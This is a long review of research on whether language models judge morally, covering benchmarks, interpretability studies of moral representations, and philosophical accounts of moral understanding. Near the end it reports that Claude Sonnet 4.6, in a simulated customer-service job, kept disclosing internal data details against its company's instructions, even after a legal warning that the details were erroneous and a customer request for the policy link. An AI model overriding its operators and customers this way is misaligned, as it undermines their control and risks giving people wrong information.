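A model that ignored every change would be stable but insensitive, so researchers also need to change something that matters. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* did this by raising the stakes in five steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended an upgrade 96% of the time when it cost a trivial fee, but only 2% of the time when it cost half of a customer's monthly pension. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and job, decisions moved steadily in one direction as the stakes rose, or hardly changed. GPT-5.4 was an exception, recommending the upgrade more often at the highest price than at the second highest.

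In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. For example, the only way to save some hostages may be to kill the leader of the gang holding them. The researchers made the benefits of breaking the rule explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

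In a survey of 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas, the same changes also made people more willing to break the rule. Family ties had the largest effect, at 12 points, followed by vivid suffering at 11 and explicit benefits at 8, whereas most of the models responded most to explicit benefits. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not always respond to the changes as people did. One model agreed with people on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but its reactions to vivid suffering were closer to people's than were the reactions of models with much higher agreement.

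Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test irrelevant changes for comparison. Shaw and colleagues tested irrelevant anecdotes on ambiguous dilemmas from the same collection, and these changed models' choices by an average of 10 to 21 points. That average counts shifts in both directions, whereas opposite shifts cancel out in Sauter and Schirmer's figures, so the numbers are not directly comparable. The consistent direction of Sauter and Schirmer's shifts suggests that the models were responding to the content of the added words. But the models had little to work out for themselves, because those words described the benefit, the suffering or the relationship directly.

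### Whether models rank what they find

When a model finds two features that conflict, it has to decide which matters more. Wasson, Song and colleagues (*Do large language models rank moral values?*, 2026) tested whether models do this consistently. They gave five models pairs of wrongs, each described in one sentence and violating one of seven principles, such as loyalty or physical care, and asked which was worse. If a model treats A as worse than B, and B as worse than C, it should treat A as worse than C. This condition is called transitivity, and no ranking can fit a model's choices without it.

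The researchers presented each of the 21 pairs of seven principles in both orders, with wrongs at six levels of severity. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model and 60 sets in all. They read off the probability that the model gave to each option instead of collecting repeated answers. In 60% of the sets, some ranking of the principles agreed with the model's more probable choice in every pair. That fell to 13% when each of those choices also had to have a probability of at least 90%. In 22% of the sets, the probabilities could have come from a mixture of several rankings.

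A consistency rate of 60% is far better than chance. The seven principles can be ranked in 7! = 5,040 ways, but there are 2²¹ = 2,097,152 ways to choose one from each of the 21 pairs, so a model choosing at random would produce a consistent ranking about once in 400 attempts. Consistency can also have a trivial cause. If the principles always appeared in the same order, a model that always chose the first option would produce a perfectly consistent ranking, and the opposite ranking if the pairs were reversed.

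The effect of presentation order was the most serious problem. Reversing the pairs changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaging the results concealed this. If a model chooses A over B 90% of the time when A comes first and 30% of the time when B comes first, the average of 60% looks like a mild preference for A. After averaging, four of the five models appeared to share almost the same ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, much as most people rank them.

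GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model. Wasson and colleagues needed access to the models' probabilities, so they excluded Claude and turned off the extended reasoning many models can do before answering. Each sentence in their test also describes one obvious wrong, so a model doesn't have to find anything. The test shows that naming the right features would not be enough for a reliable verdict.

### Scores against philosophers' criteria

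*MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, pairs dilemmas with lists of points that human experts think a good analysis should include. Leading models' answers included only about 60% to 75% of these points, which suggested that even the best models miss much of what matters. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar, who also worked on *Discerning What Matters* and MORPH-1K, argue that the benchmark underestimated the models because the experts were listing criteria while the models were writing ordinary answers, which rarely mention every relevant consideration.

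Zhu and Lazar asked models to write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas. The lists by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of what the experts had included, compared with 68% to 72% for the same models' ordinary answers. In 100 dilemmas selected to favour the experts, 11 models contributed 5,748 points that the experts lacked, while the experts contributed 2,542 that the models lacked.

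Most of the models' additional points concerned how to reason or give advice, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or admitting uncertainty. The models and the experts were much closer on consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles, where 1,448 points appeared only in the models' lists and 1,330 only in the experts'.

Zhu and Lazar also objected to the wording of the criteria. Some combined several demands or required an answer to make a point in a particular way, although the benchmark's instructions called for general criteria. They used GPT-5.4 to propose more general wording and Gemini 3.1 Pro to review it. Rewriting 44% of the criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9% to 89.3%.

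The increase shows how much a score can depend on wording, but easier criteria would raise anyone's score. As Zhu and Lazar acknowledge, it is unclear whether the original scores were better or worse than a person's, because nobody had asked people to write ordinary answers to the same dilemmas. Small models did almost as well as large ones. A model with 3 billion weights covered 81% of the experts' criteria, and one with 4 billion scored 89% after the rewriting. Either this kind of moral knowledge is easy to learn from text, or the test is too easy to separate good models from mediocre ones.

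### Why the conclusions differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how many features a model is allowed to list. Kilov and colleagues allowed five, so each irrelevant feature took up one of the five places. Zhu and Lazar measured how many of the experts' points appeared in a model's list, and a longer list is likely to include more of them. A list of 25 considerations for Ethan would almost certainly mention the children's welfare, but it might also mention a dozen things that don't matter. Someone who needs advice wants to know which considerations are decisive, and a test that doesn't penalise irrelevant ones can't measure whether a model can pick those out.

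Whether and how a study compares models with people also matters. Kilov and colleagues used selected answers, MoReBench used expert-written criteria, and MORPH-1K had no human answers for comparison. Irrelevant details can affect people too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made shoppers more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made people less helpful. They did not test people with the anecdotes from their study, so their results don't show that models are more easily distracted than people.

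The tests of features favour the models because the prompts are requests for the relevant features of a case, or for criteria for judging an analysis of it, which gives the model a hint that there is something to find. A model sorting Tom's post while Maya is away would get no such hint. The simulated jobs in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* are closer to that situation, but each script sets up the conflict in advance and leads to a single decision.

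The models in the 2025 experiments are also several generations old now. The 2026 studies included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their developers have since released more capable models. Newer models may be better at picking relevant features out of neutral descriptions, but the 2026 studies would not have shown this, because their stories mostly made those features obvious.

The second experiment of 2025 therefore remains the best evidence on whether models notice features that nobody has pointed out. Answers from three of its six models were about as good as selected human answers, which suggests that a model can learn to find such features without a list, at least when someone asks for them. The experiment used only 12 stories, too few to establish how reliably models do this. Researchers could test this better by rewriting MORPH-1K's stories in neutral language and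 asking current models only what the character should do. They could then remove the decisive detail, such as the newspapers on Tom's doormat, and see whether the advice changes.

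## What has been found inside language models that judge

Researchers can change a story and see whether a model's verdict changes. If they have the model's weights, they can also examine the internal activity that produces the verdict, to find out whether the model represents consent or danger and whether that representation affects the verdict.

### Reading a model and changing it

At each word or part of a word, and after each layer, a language model has a hidden state, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. It computes its next word from the last of these. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states. Suppose researchers collect hundreds of stories about letters, and in half of them the owner agreed to the reading. The probe computes

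*p* = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is positive for the stories with consent and negative for the others. If the probe also works on new stories, the hidden state contains information about consent, and *w* is the direction in which it varies.

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone choosing a concept first. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each hidden state as a sum

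*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

where the *d*s are directions from a large learned set and nearly all of the *f*s are zero. Researchers call each direction a feature, and name it afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most. The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o came from a tool of this kind.

Neither tool shows that the model uses the information researchers can read from it. For example, a hidden state might have only two numbers, where the first is 1 if Tom agreed and the second is 1 if the envelope was sealed. If the model outputs "wrong" exactly when the second number is 1, a probe can still read perfectly from the first number whether Tom agreed, even though that number has no effect on the verdict.

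Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a gap between the features a probe uses to detect truthfulness and those that influence the model's answers. They used a sparse autoencoder to break down a truthfulness probe for Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights, into features. Only about 12% of the features that mattered most to the probe were also among those to which the model's own answers of "true" or "false" were most sensitive. Removing features from this overlap reversed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

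Researchers therefore have to intervene on a model to find out what it uses to reach a verdict. They might run it on two stories that differ only in Tom's phone call, copy one component's activity from the first run into the second, and see whether the verdict changes. They can also remove a component's contribution, or steer the model by adding a direction to its hidden state.

Steering is the least reliable of these as evidence, because it can push a feature far beyond its normal values. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined a feature in a small Gemma model that is active when a question concerns someone or something unknown to the model. Strong steering with this feature makes the model decline to answer. But when Che and Li copied in the values that the feature has on real questions, the model's behaviour barely changed. They recommend measuring how much of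 the difference in the model's behaviour between two inputs the feature's ordinary values can reproduce, and how much disappears when those values are removed. They also warn that if several components carry the same information, removing one may have no effect even though the model uses that information.

### A moral direction in BERT

The search for moral representations began with older models. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, studied BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions such as "Should I lie?" and computed a representation of each question. They then used principal component analysis, as Guarini had, to find the direction along which these representations varied most. A phrase's moral score is its position along this direction,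 scaled so that "killing people" scores −1.

"Killing time" scored 0.4, so the score did not depend on the verb alone. Schramowski and colleagues put the same questions to 29 students and 234 online participants, and the scores correlated with the proportion who answered yes, at 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online participants. The direction also picked the more acceptable of two similar statements in 84% of 966 pairs from the ETHICS dataset, without any training on that dataset. But it scored "eating meat" at −0.6, the same as "stealing", although the online participants mostly approved of eating meat.

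The direction explained only about a quarter of the variation among the verbs. The researchers had chosen verbs that earlier work had classed as good, bad or in between, so the contrast between good and bad came from their selection. When they started from random verbs instead, the main direction correlated at most moderately with people's answers. Helping and stealing also differ in how pleasant, legal and popular they are, and the direction may reflect any of these differences.

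The study could not show what BERT used to reach verdicts, because BERT was not giving any. The researchers used the scores to filter the output of another model, GPT-2, which reduced the proportion of test prompts that led to at least one extremely toxic continuation from 9.8% to 1.2%. This shows that the score was useful, but it provides no evidence about how either model works without the filter.

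### Separate moral concerns

A single scale from bad to good can't distinguish cruelty from disloyalty. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for finer distinctions using Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion weights, half trained only to predict text and half also trained to follow instructions.

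For each of five moral concerns, researchers averaged the hidden states for about 200 one-sentence scenarios and subtracted the average for a comparison group, such as breaches of social convention. They tested the resulting directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven text-only models, and for all five concerns, the posts scored higher on the relevant direction than the examples of social norms did.

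The separation was real but modest, with a typical gap of 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at whichever layer gave the best result. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a randomly chosen post about the concern would outscore a randomly chosen social-norm example between 55% and 69% of the time. The scenarios were not generally worded more negatively than the social norms, so the directions were probably not just detecting unpleasantness.

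Nobody had given the text-only models a list of moral concerns, so they must have learned these distinctions by predicting text. Further training changed these distinctions but did not create them. In the smaller Llama model, for example, the direction pointed the wrong way in 33% of layers before instruction training and in 4% afterwards.

Yu and colleagues also steered the models by adding the direction for a moral concern in varying amounts. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the model's score for that concern on a moral questionnaire rose roughly in proportion to the amount added. Steering with ten features from a sparse autoencoder usually worked at least as well. These results show that the directions can influence what a model endorses. By Che and Li's standard, they don't show that the model relies on the directions when nobody is steering it. The questionnaire also tests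 agreement with statements about concerns such as fairness, which is different from judging a case.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied how such directions are arranged in three OLMo models with 1 to 7 billion weights. The models come from the Allen Institute for AI, which also developed Delphi. Reblitz-Richardson added liberty to the five concerns and trained a separate probe for each of the six on 32 moral sentences and 32 matched neutral ones.

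If the model had only one detector for moral content, the six directions would be nearly the same, with cosines close to 1. The cosines would instead be close to 0 if the concerns had nothing in common. The average was 0.26 in the main model, which suggests six distinct directions with a shared component. The average for six non-moral concepts, including tense, grammaticality and topic, was only 0.013.

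This comparison is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The six moral concerns share a category, whereas tense and topic do not, so it is unsurprising that only the moral directions overlap. Six kinds of emotion would make a better control. Reblitz-Richardson did not test this, and acknowledges that the shared component might be emotional charge rather than morality.

### How models represent a dilemma

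Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on 15 types of dilemma, one for each pair of concerns. In one story, care conflicts with authority when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would leave the patient in pain for hours longer. Each probe learned to distinguish its dilemmas from matched neutral sentences.

The directions for the two concerns define a plane, and one can calculate how much of the dilemma's direction lies in it. If *d* is the dilemma's direction, with length 1, the proportion is

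*S* = |projection of *d* onto the plane|²

*S* averaged 12% at the best layer for each dilemma. It was about 4% for planes defined by two concerns that were not in the dilemma, and 0.1% for random directions. The dilemma's two concerns contributed about equally. A dilemma's representation therefore reflects the particular concerns that conflict in it.

Reblitz-Richardson interprets most of the remaining 88% as specific to the conflict, such as the tension between the concerns, and takes this to mean that the model represents a conflict before resolving it. But Reblitz-Richardson also acknowledges that much of it may reflect writing style, because the dilemmas are short stories and the sentences about single concerns are plain statements.

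Imprecise measurement may account for more of what looks new in a dilemma's direction. Reblitz-Richardson calculated the direction for a single concern by two methods, using the same sentences, and the results had a cosine of about 0.7, so they shared only about half of their squared length (0.7² = 0.49). Estimates from two different sets of stories had cosines of at most 0.21, an overlap of about 4%, although one set had only five stories per concern. A dilemma's direction could therefore look mostly new without representing any conflict. Researchers could test whether it represents conflict by using stories in the same style that involve both concerns but no conflict, such as one about a nurse who relieves a patient's pain by following protocol.

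### Moral content, any judgment, or the word "morally"

A component that responds more to moral sentences than to neutral ones may be responding to something other than their moral content. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) listed the neurons that one model activated on 54 moral prompts, using descriptions of the neurons written by another AI system. Only about 5% of the neurons had descriptions related to ethics. The descriptions of some of the most active neurons concerned the setting, such as the lever in a trolley case. The study didn't intervene on the neurons, so it doesn't show which of them affected the model's verdicts.

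In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) designed an experiment to tell whether a component of a model is responding to a moral topic, to the need to judge someone's conduct, or to the word "morally". The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" contains all three, so a component that changes the answer could be responding to any of them.

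The study used pairs of short phrases, each written so that one version is better than the other by a particular standard. Five annotators who did not know the intended standards rated 242 pairs, and 227 were kept based on their ratings.

| Standard | Example of a better version | Replacement in the worse version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a crying child at the playground | "Mocking" | 80 |
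| Prudence | Inspecting the tent before the first camping trip | "Forgetting" | 37 |
| Etiquette | Greeting the host when you arrive at a party | "Avoiding" | 22 |
| Aesthetics | Trimming the hedges in front of a historic mansion | "Hacking" | 24 |
| Evidence | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | "Trusting" | 24 |
| None (descriptive) | The harvest after a season of steady rain | "severe drought" | 40 |

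The annotators' average moral rating, on a scale from 0 to 3, was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs judged by the four other standards.

Liga and colleagues gave the phrases to 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. Each phrase followed two fixed example sentences and ended in either "is morally" or "is". The model's score was the total probability it gave to 14 positive next words, such as "justified", minus the total for 14 negative ones, such as "wrong".

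They then examined attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to later ones. For each pair, they ran the model on the worse version but copied in one head's output from the better version. The resulting change in the score is that head's effect, *e*. A head's share of the effect on a pair is

share = |*e*| / Σ|*e*|

where the sum covers all the heads in the model. In each model, the researchers had already picked out ten heads that seemed moral, using 73 other moral pairs and a set of descriptive controls.

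The ten heads contributed about equally to moral verdicts, such as the one on mocking a child, and to verdicts by the other four standards, such as the one on snubbing a host, so they were not specifically moral. Their share on moral pairs, divided by their share on pairs judged by the other standards, averaged 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals were inside the range that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful difference.

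The models' preferences also depend partly on these heads. When the prompt contained "morally", replacing the heads' output with its average removed 23% of the preference for the better version in moral pairs and 28% in pairs judged by other standards. Without the word, it removed 18% and 21%. Liga and colleagues repeated the test on 400 sentences from ETHICS, a dataset they had not written. Removing the ten heads eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

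The heads' role is not limited to judging conduct. In another 58 pairs, something good or bad simply happened to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. When the word "morally" was left out, the heads had the same share on these pairs as on those about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence. Their share was somewhat lower on pairs about things, such as the harvest, but still about four times that of random heads.

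Features from sparse autoencoders were even less specific to morality than the heads. The features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones mostly responded to the word "morally". When the harvest phrases ended in "is morally", they activated these features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Without "morally", moral phrases activated them only 1% to 33% as strongly as they had with it. The autoencoders also missed most of what changed between the two versions of a pair, so the models may have moral features that the autoencoders can't find.

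The first controls could easily have led to the opposite conclusion, that most of the model was devoted to morality. They concerned things like weather and buildings, and had different endings and answer words from the moral pairs. In the smallest Llama model, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on these controls. When the controls were other kinds of judgment in the same wording, the average effect was almost the same for moral and non-moral pairs.

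### Telling moral matters from other matters

The models distinguish moral matters from others. When Liga and colleagues ended a phrase with "is a matter of" and gave five examples, the models chose the annotators' standard for 81% to 92% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five standards.

This ability goes beyond recognising topics. The researchers wrote 23 pairs of scenarios in which the only difference was who would suffer the consequences. For example, a driver who sets off with a child's seatbelt unfastened raises a moral matter, while a driver who leaves their own unfastened raises mainly a matter of prudence. A classifier trained on the main set of phrases identified the moral scenario from the models' hidden states in 90% of the pairs. The models' own verdicts were often harsher when someone else was at risk, and never reliably milder.

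Much of this information seems to have little effect on verdicts. A classifier identified the standard from the output of the ten heads with 83% accuracy, but did equally well with ten random heads. In the eight smallest models, the researchers removed the direction associated with moral words from one layer. In seven of them, this weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11%, and weakened preferences on the other pairs less or not at all. These results may underestimate how much the models use the information, since other layers could carry copies of it.

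These results are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues, because a model can have separate directions for care, fairness and other concerns and still use the same heads to turn any of them into approval or disapproval. Yu and colleagues tested what the models distinguish, while Liga and colleagues tested mainly which components produce the verdict.

### Moral features or a sense of better and worse

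The models seem to have learned both, but the causal evidence is much stronger for the general sense of better and worse. *Value Entanglement* (2026) asked models to rate sentences separately for moral, grammatical and economic value, and reports that some models conflate the three. Such a model might rate a kind act lower because the sentence describing it was ungrammatical.

Using the same machinery for moral judgment and other tasks is not in itself a defect. Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgment or apply a general capacity for evaluating conduct, and those who hold the second view don't conclude that people can't judge morally. It matters more whether the right facts about a case reach the shared machinery.

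None of these studies answers that question, because being a moral matter is not a morally relevant feature as consent and danger are. A model could classify Maya's opening of the letter as a moral matter and still ignore Tom's phone call. The pairs written by Liga and colleagues also don't show what a model bases its verdict on. A model may rate comforting a child as better than mocking one because it represents the child's distress, or because "mocking" usually appears alongside disapproval in its training text.

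Most of the evidence about what models use to judge also comes from models with at most 14 billion weights completing phrases of a few words. Liga and colleagues gave even the instruction-trained models plain text to complete, without a conversation or a chance to reason first. When they instead asked the models to choose between "Option A" and "Option B", the ten heads mattered more than every random set of heads in only about half of the models. Larger models that reason at length might reach their verdicts differently.

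To test for consent more directly, researchers could first use unrelated stories, about borrowed cars or medical treatment, to find where a model represents whether someone agreed. They would then copy the value of that representation from the story in which Tom phones into the one in which he doesn't. If the model uses consent, its verdict should move towards "permissible", and the reverse change should undo the effect. The same change should make little difference if Tom agreed only because someone threatened him. Guarini was able to find contributory standards in his network with a simpler version of this test, because he had given each phrase its own code and didn't have to search for its representation.

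## Whether reliable verdicts amount to moral judgment

Suppose researchers build a system whose verdicts are as good as a wise person's in every test they can think of. Maya can tell it about Tom's letter, the newspapers on his doormat and anything else she notices, and it always gives an answer that a wise friend would accept. Philosophers would still disagree about whether it was judging morally. It might not respond to the right reasons, understand why its verdicts are correct, be able to justify them, or care about the people involved.

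Opinions about existing systems differ. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes them as "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". May told UAB Reporter that he does not believe current systems have moral competence, although future ones might. People with these opposing views could still agree about how good the systems' answers are.

### Acting for the right reasons

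In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against autonomous weapons, which operate without direct human control. They wanted objections that better technology could never remove. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a post on a philosophy blog, sets out one of them as follows:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that people could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
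2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

The first premise assumes that designers have to write down, step by step, everything a machine does. Purves and his colleagues rely on philosophers such as Dancy and McDowell for the second. McDowell thought that mechanically applying any set of moral rules, however subtle, would sometimes give an answer that struck people as wrong.

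Learning from examples undermines the first premise. As Philosophical Disquisitions points out, designers can write instructions for finding patterns in sample cases without writing any moral principles. One could reply that a trained network's weights are themselves a code, but then a network that matched a wise person's verdicts would show that moral judgment is codifiable, and the second premise would be false.

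Purves and his colleagues also object that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. They accept that an autonomous weapon might identify targets better than a soldier and react faster. The blog post gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgment who attacks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a weapon that does so only 5% of the time. Purves and his colleagues reply that just war theory requires combatants to act for the right reasons, not merely to do what those reasons support. They compare the weapon with a sociopathic soldier, who is unmoved by moral considerations, and with a racist soldier. Most people would be uneasy about sending either to war, even if he attacked only legitimate targets.

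On one account that Purves and his colleagues discuss, acting for a reason requires something like a belief that the reason counts in favour of the act. On another, the reason has to strike the agent as important when the agent thinks about the act. They hold that machines cannot meet either requirement. They conclude that there is a strong reason not to use autonomous weapons, though large enough benefits could outweigh it.

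Learning from examples does not answer this objection. Training can make a network's verdict depend on whether Tom agreed, and researchers can confirm this by changing that fact. But a smoke alarm depends on smoke in the same way without taking it as a reason for anything. A network that gives weight to consent unless it was obtained by threats is much less like a smoke alarm. Purves and his colleagues still need an argument that even this network has nothing like a belief about what counts as a reason.

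*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers can act for the wrong reasons. It argues that a weapon incapable of acting for a wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. This may be a good argument about which to deploy, but the paper accepts that the weapon does not act for the right reason.

### Competence and its imitation

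The 2026 roadmap by Haas and colleagues concerns whether a model bases its outputs on morally relevant considerations, which is easier to test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) traces the roadmap's distinction between performance and competence to the linguist Noam Chomsky. For Chomsky, competence is a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance is the use of that knowledge in actual situations. For example, a tired speaker may garble a sentence but still know the grammar.

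People who reliably speak well usually do so because they know the language. But a language model could give good moral answers without exercising moral judgment, because its training text contains many discussions of moral problems. It is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem.

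A model that learns from patterns in its training data isn't necessarily a mere imitator. It may have learned what people usually write about trolleys and footbridges, or it may have learned how consent and danger affect whether an act is wrong. Only the second kind of knowledge would help with a case unlike any that people have discussed.

Haas and colleagues therefore want to use questions that models have not seen before and cannot answer by guessing what the questioner wants to hear. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They would also change the relevant and irrelevant details of each question, as well as its format. In one case they cite, models gave opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether they had to answer briefly in their own words or choose from a list, so the answers could not have depended only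 on the facts of the case.

These tests still require someone to decide which details are relevant. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes to test first for four structural conditions that a consistent judge would meet whatever its values:

- Verdict stability (*S*): rewording a case does not change the verdict.
- Monotonicity (*M*): as the stakes rise, verdicts stay the same or move in one direction.
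- Decisiveness (*D*): the model makes the same choice when it meets the same case again.
- Pareto viability (*P*): when everyone affected prefers one option and the relevant authorities permit it, the model chooses that option.

The first three have a maximum of 1 and a minimum of 0. For the fourth, *P* = 2*c* − 1, where *c* is the proportion of such clear cases in which the model chooses the agreed option, and a negative *P* counts as zero. The overall score is

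*C* = (*S* × *M* × *D* × *P*)^(1/4)

so a model that fails any condition completely scores zero. Consider a program that always declines to act. It is perfectly stable, monotonic and decisive. But everyone wants action in half of the clear cases and inaction in the other half, so *c* is 0.5, *P* is 0 and the program scores zero. Averaged over three simulated jobs, the nine models' scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.75.

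The conditions are better at revealing incompetence than at establishing competence. A program that declined to act unless everyone wanted it to would score 1 without considering how much harm was at stake. Similarly, in a case about a chemical leak, several smaller models scored highly by consistently doing what an engineer asked, whether the leak was contained or threatened a school.

Decisiveness is also a questionable requirement. The dilemmas are designed to have two defensible options, and a wise person who found them evenly balanced might choose differently on different days. If that person chose each option half the time, *D* would be 1 − 4(0.5)(0.5) = 0, and so would the overall score. The paper requires decisiveness on the grounds that nobody can predict or account for a choice that amounts to a coin flip. That is a good reason to want a deployed machine to be decisive, but it does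 not show that an indecisive judge lacks moral competence.

The paper offers two explanations for the models' instability. A model may have a consistent policy that superficial wording partly obscures, which Chomsky would call competence with unreliable performance. Or it may have no such policy, and the wording is part of what determines the verdict. The results fit both explanations. Researchers could look for further evidence inside a model by checking whether it represents Tom's danger equally strongly in every version of the story, even when its verdicts vary. If it does, it would at least be registering the same facts each time.

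One result suggests that a model can apply a principle consistently without understanding why it matters. In a simulated job at a financial company, a customer asks how the company handles personal data. The model may disclose the details, but its instructions favour sending a link to the online policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the details, while Kimi K2.6 followed the company's preference 85% to 90% of the time. Their overall scores were nearly equal, at 0.81 and 0.80, because the test favours neither principle. But Claude still insisted on disclosure after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Its *P* of 0.43 means it chose the agreed option in about 72% of the clear cases. Someone who understood why openness matters would see that giving customers wrong information does not serve that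 purpose.

### Understanding why

According to the philosopher Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony* (2013), to understand why an act is wrong, a person must correctly judge that it is wrong and what makes it wrong, and must have six abilities. She must be able to follow someone else's explanation, give one in her own words, infer the verdict from the reason, infer the reason from the verdict, and make each of these two inferences in similar cases. If Maya understands why she should not read Tom's letter, she can also work out that she should not listen to his voicemail, and explain why.

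Suppose Maya asks a reliable adviser, who answers only "Don't", and she puts the letter down. Hills calls a moral verdict given without reasons "pure moral testimony". Maya has done the right thing and may know that it is right, but because she wasn't told why, she will have to ask again about the voicemail.

Hills thinks Maya's act also lacks moral worth, which requires doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives the correct change out of duty with one who does so out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone said it was right. This shopkeeper may mean well, but does not act for the reasons that make giving the correct change right.

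People usually want more than a reliable source on moral matters. Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, imagines someone who says that raising sales tax by 1% would bring in a certain sum. A listener might check whether the speaker knows about tax, then believe the figure. If the speaker says the increase would be morally wrong, the listener will want to know why. Hills cites the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who responds to moral criticism of his plans by asking what the critic's reasons are, not whether the critic is an expert.

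A network trained on verdict labels starts out much like someone who defers to a moral adviser, since every label is pure moral testimony. But after training it can classify cases that nobody has labelled, while the person who defers has to consult the adviser each time. The network is more like an apprentice who now works alone after learning from a teacher who only ever said "right" or "wrong". The apprentice may have learned to respond to moral features such as consent, or only to guess what the teacher would say, which is still deference even if the teacher has left.

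Researchers could test a model for this kind of deference by changing what people in a story think while keeping the other facts the same. For example, Tom's neighbours might all approve of someone reading his letter, though Tom has not agreed and nobody is in danger. A model that responds to consent should still output "wrong". If the verdict changed, that would suggest the model was tracking opinion. The researchers would have to avoid stories in which people's opinions are themselves morally relevant.

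A network that outputs only verdicts cannot give or follow explanations, so it lacks some of Hills's six abilities. A language model might pass tests of all six, but this would not settle whether it understands, because Hills's definition also requires judging that the act is wrong. Someone who doubts that machines can judge will say that the model has the abilities without the understanding, so Hills's account alone cannot show that the model judges.

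Other philosophers reject Hills's account. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account cannot explain why first-hand experience matters to it. Someone whose friend has read their private letters may understand that wrong better than someone who can only explain it well. If so, a machine that has learned about betrayal only from text might lack some moral understanding, however good its explanations. *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity* (Croce 2019) notes that philosophers also dispute whether moral understanding involves an ability to reason at all.

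A reliable adviser can be valuable even if it doesn't pass on its understanding. Hills discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, a man who opposes sexism but often fails to recognise it. He would do better to believe the women who point it out, even when he can't see their reasons. People with poor judgment could have the same reason to rely on a machine.

### Being able to justify

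Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, not by what it is made of. They can say that a system is judging if it sorts cases as a wise person does and adjusts its verdicts when the relevant facts change. If critics object that the system cannot state its reasons, functionalists can reply that people often can't either. Most of the people Cushman and colleagues tested drew a moral distinction they could not justify, yet nobody concludes that they were not judging.

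The usual answer is that one can still ask people for reasons and hold them to what they say. Maya may first say that a letter is private because the envelope is sealed. If a friend mentions an open diary, she has to find a better reason or reconsider her verdict. If she then appeals to the owner's consent instead, the friend can remind her of this when she wants to look through someone's phone. Even reasons she thought of only after reaching her verdict commit her to judgments about later cases.

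A chatbot can take part in the first half of this exchange, since it can offer reasons and revise them. It is less clear whether those reasons commit it to anything. Researchers could test this by asking for its reason in one case, using that reason to predict its verdicts in others, and checking the predictions in separate conversations. *Position* argues that current evaluations pay too little attention to such intermediate reasoning. If the predictions held, the chatbot would be more consistent than many people. If they failed, its explanations would have little connection to its verdicts.

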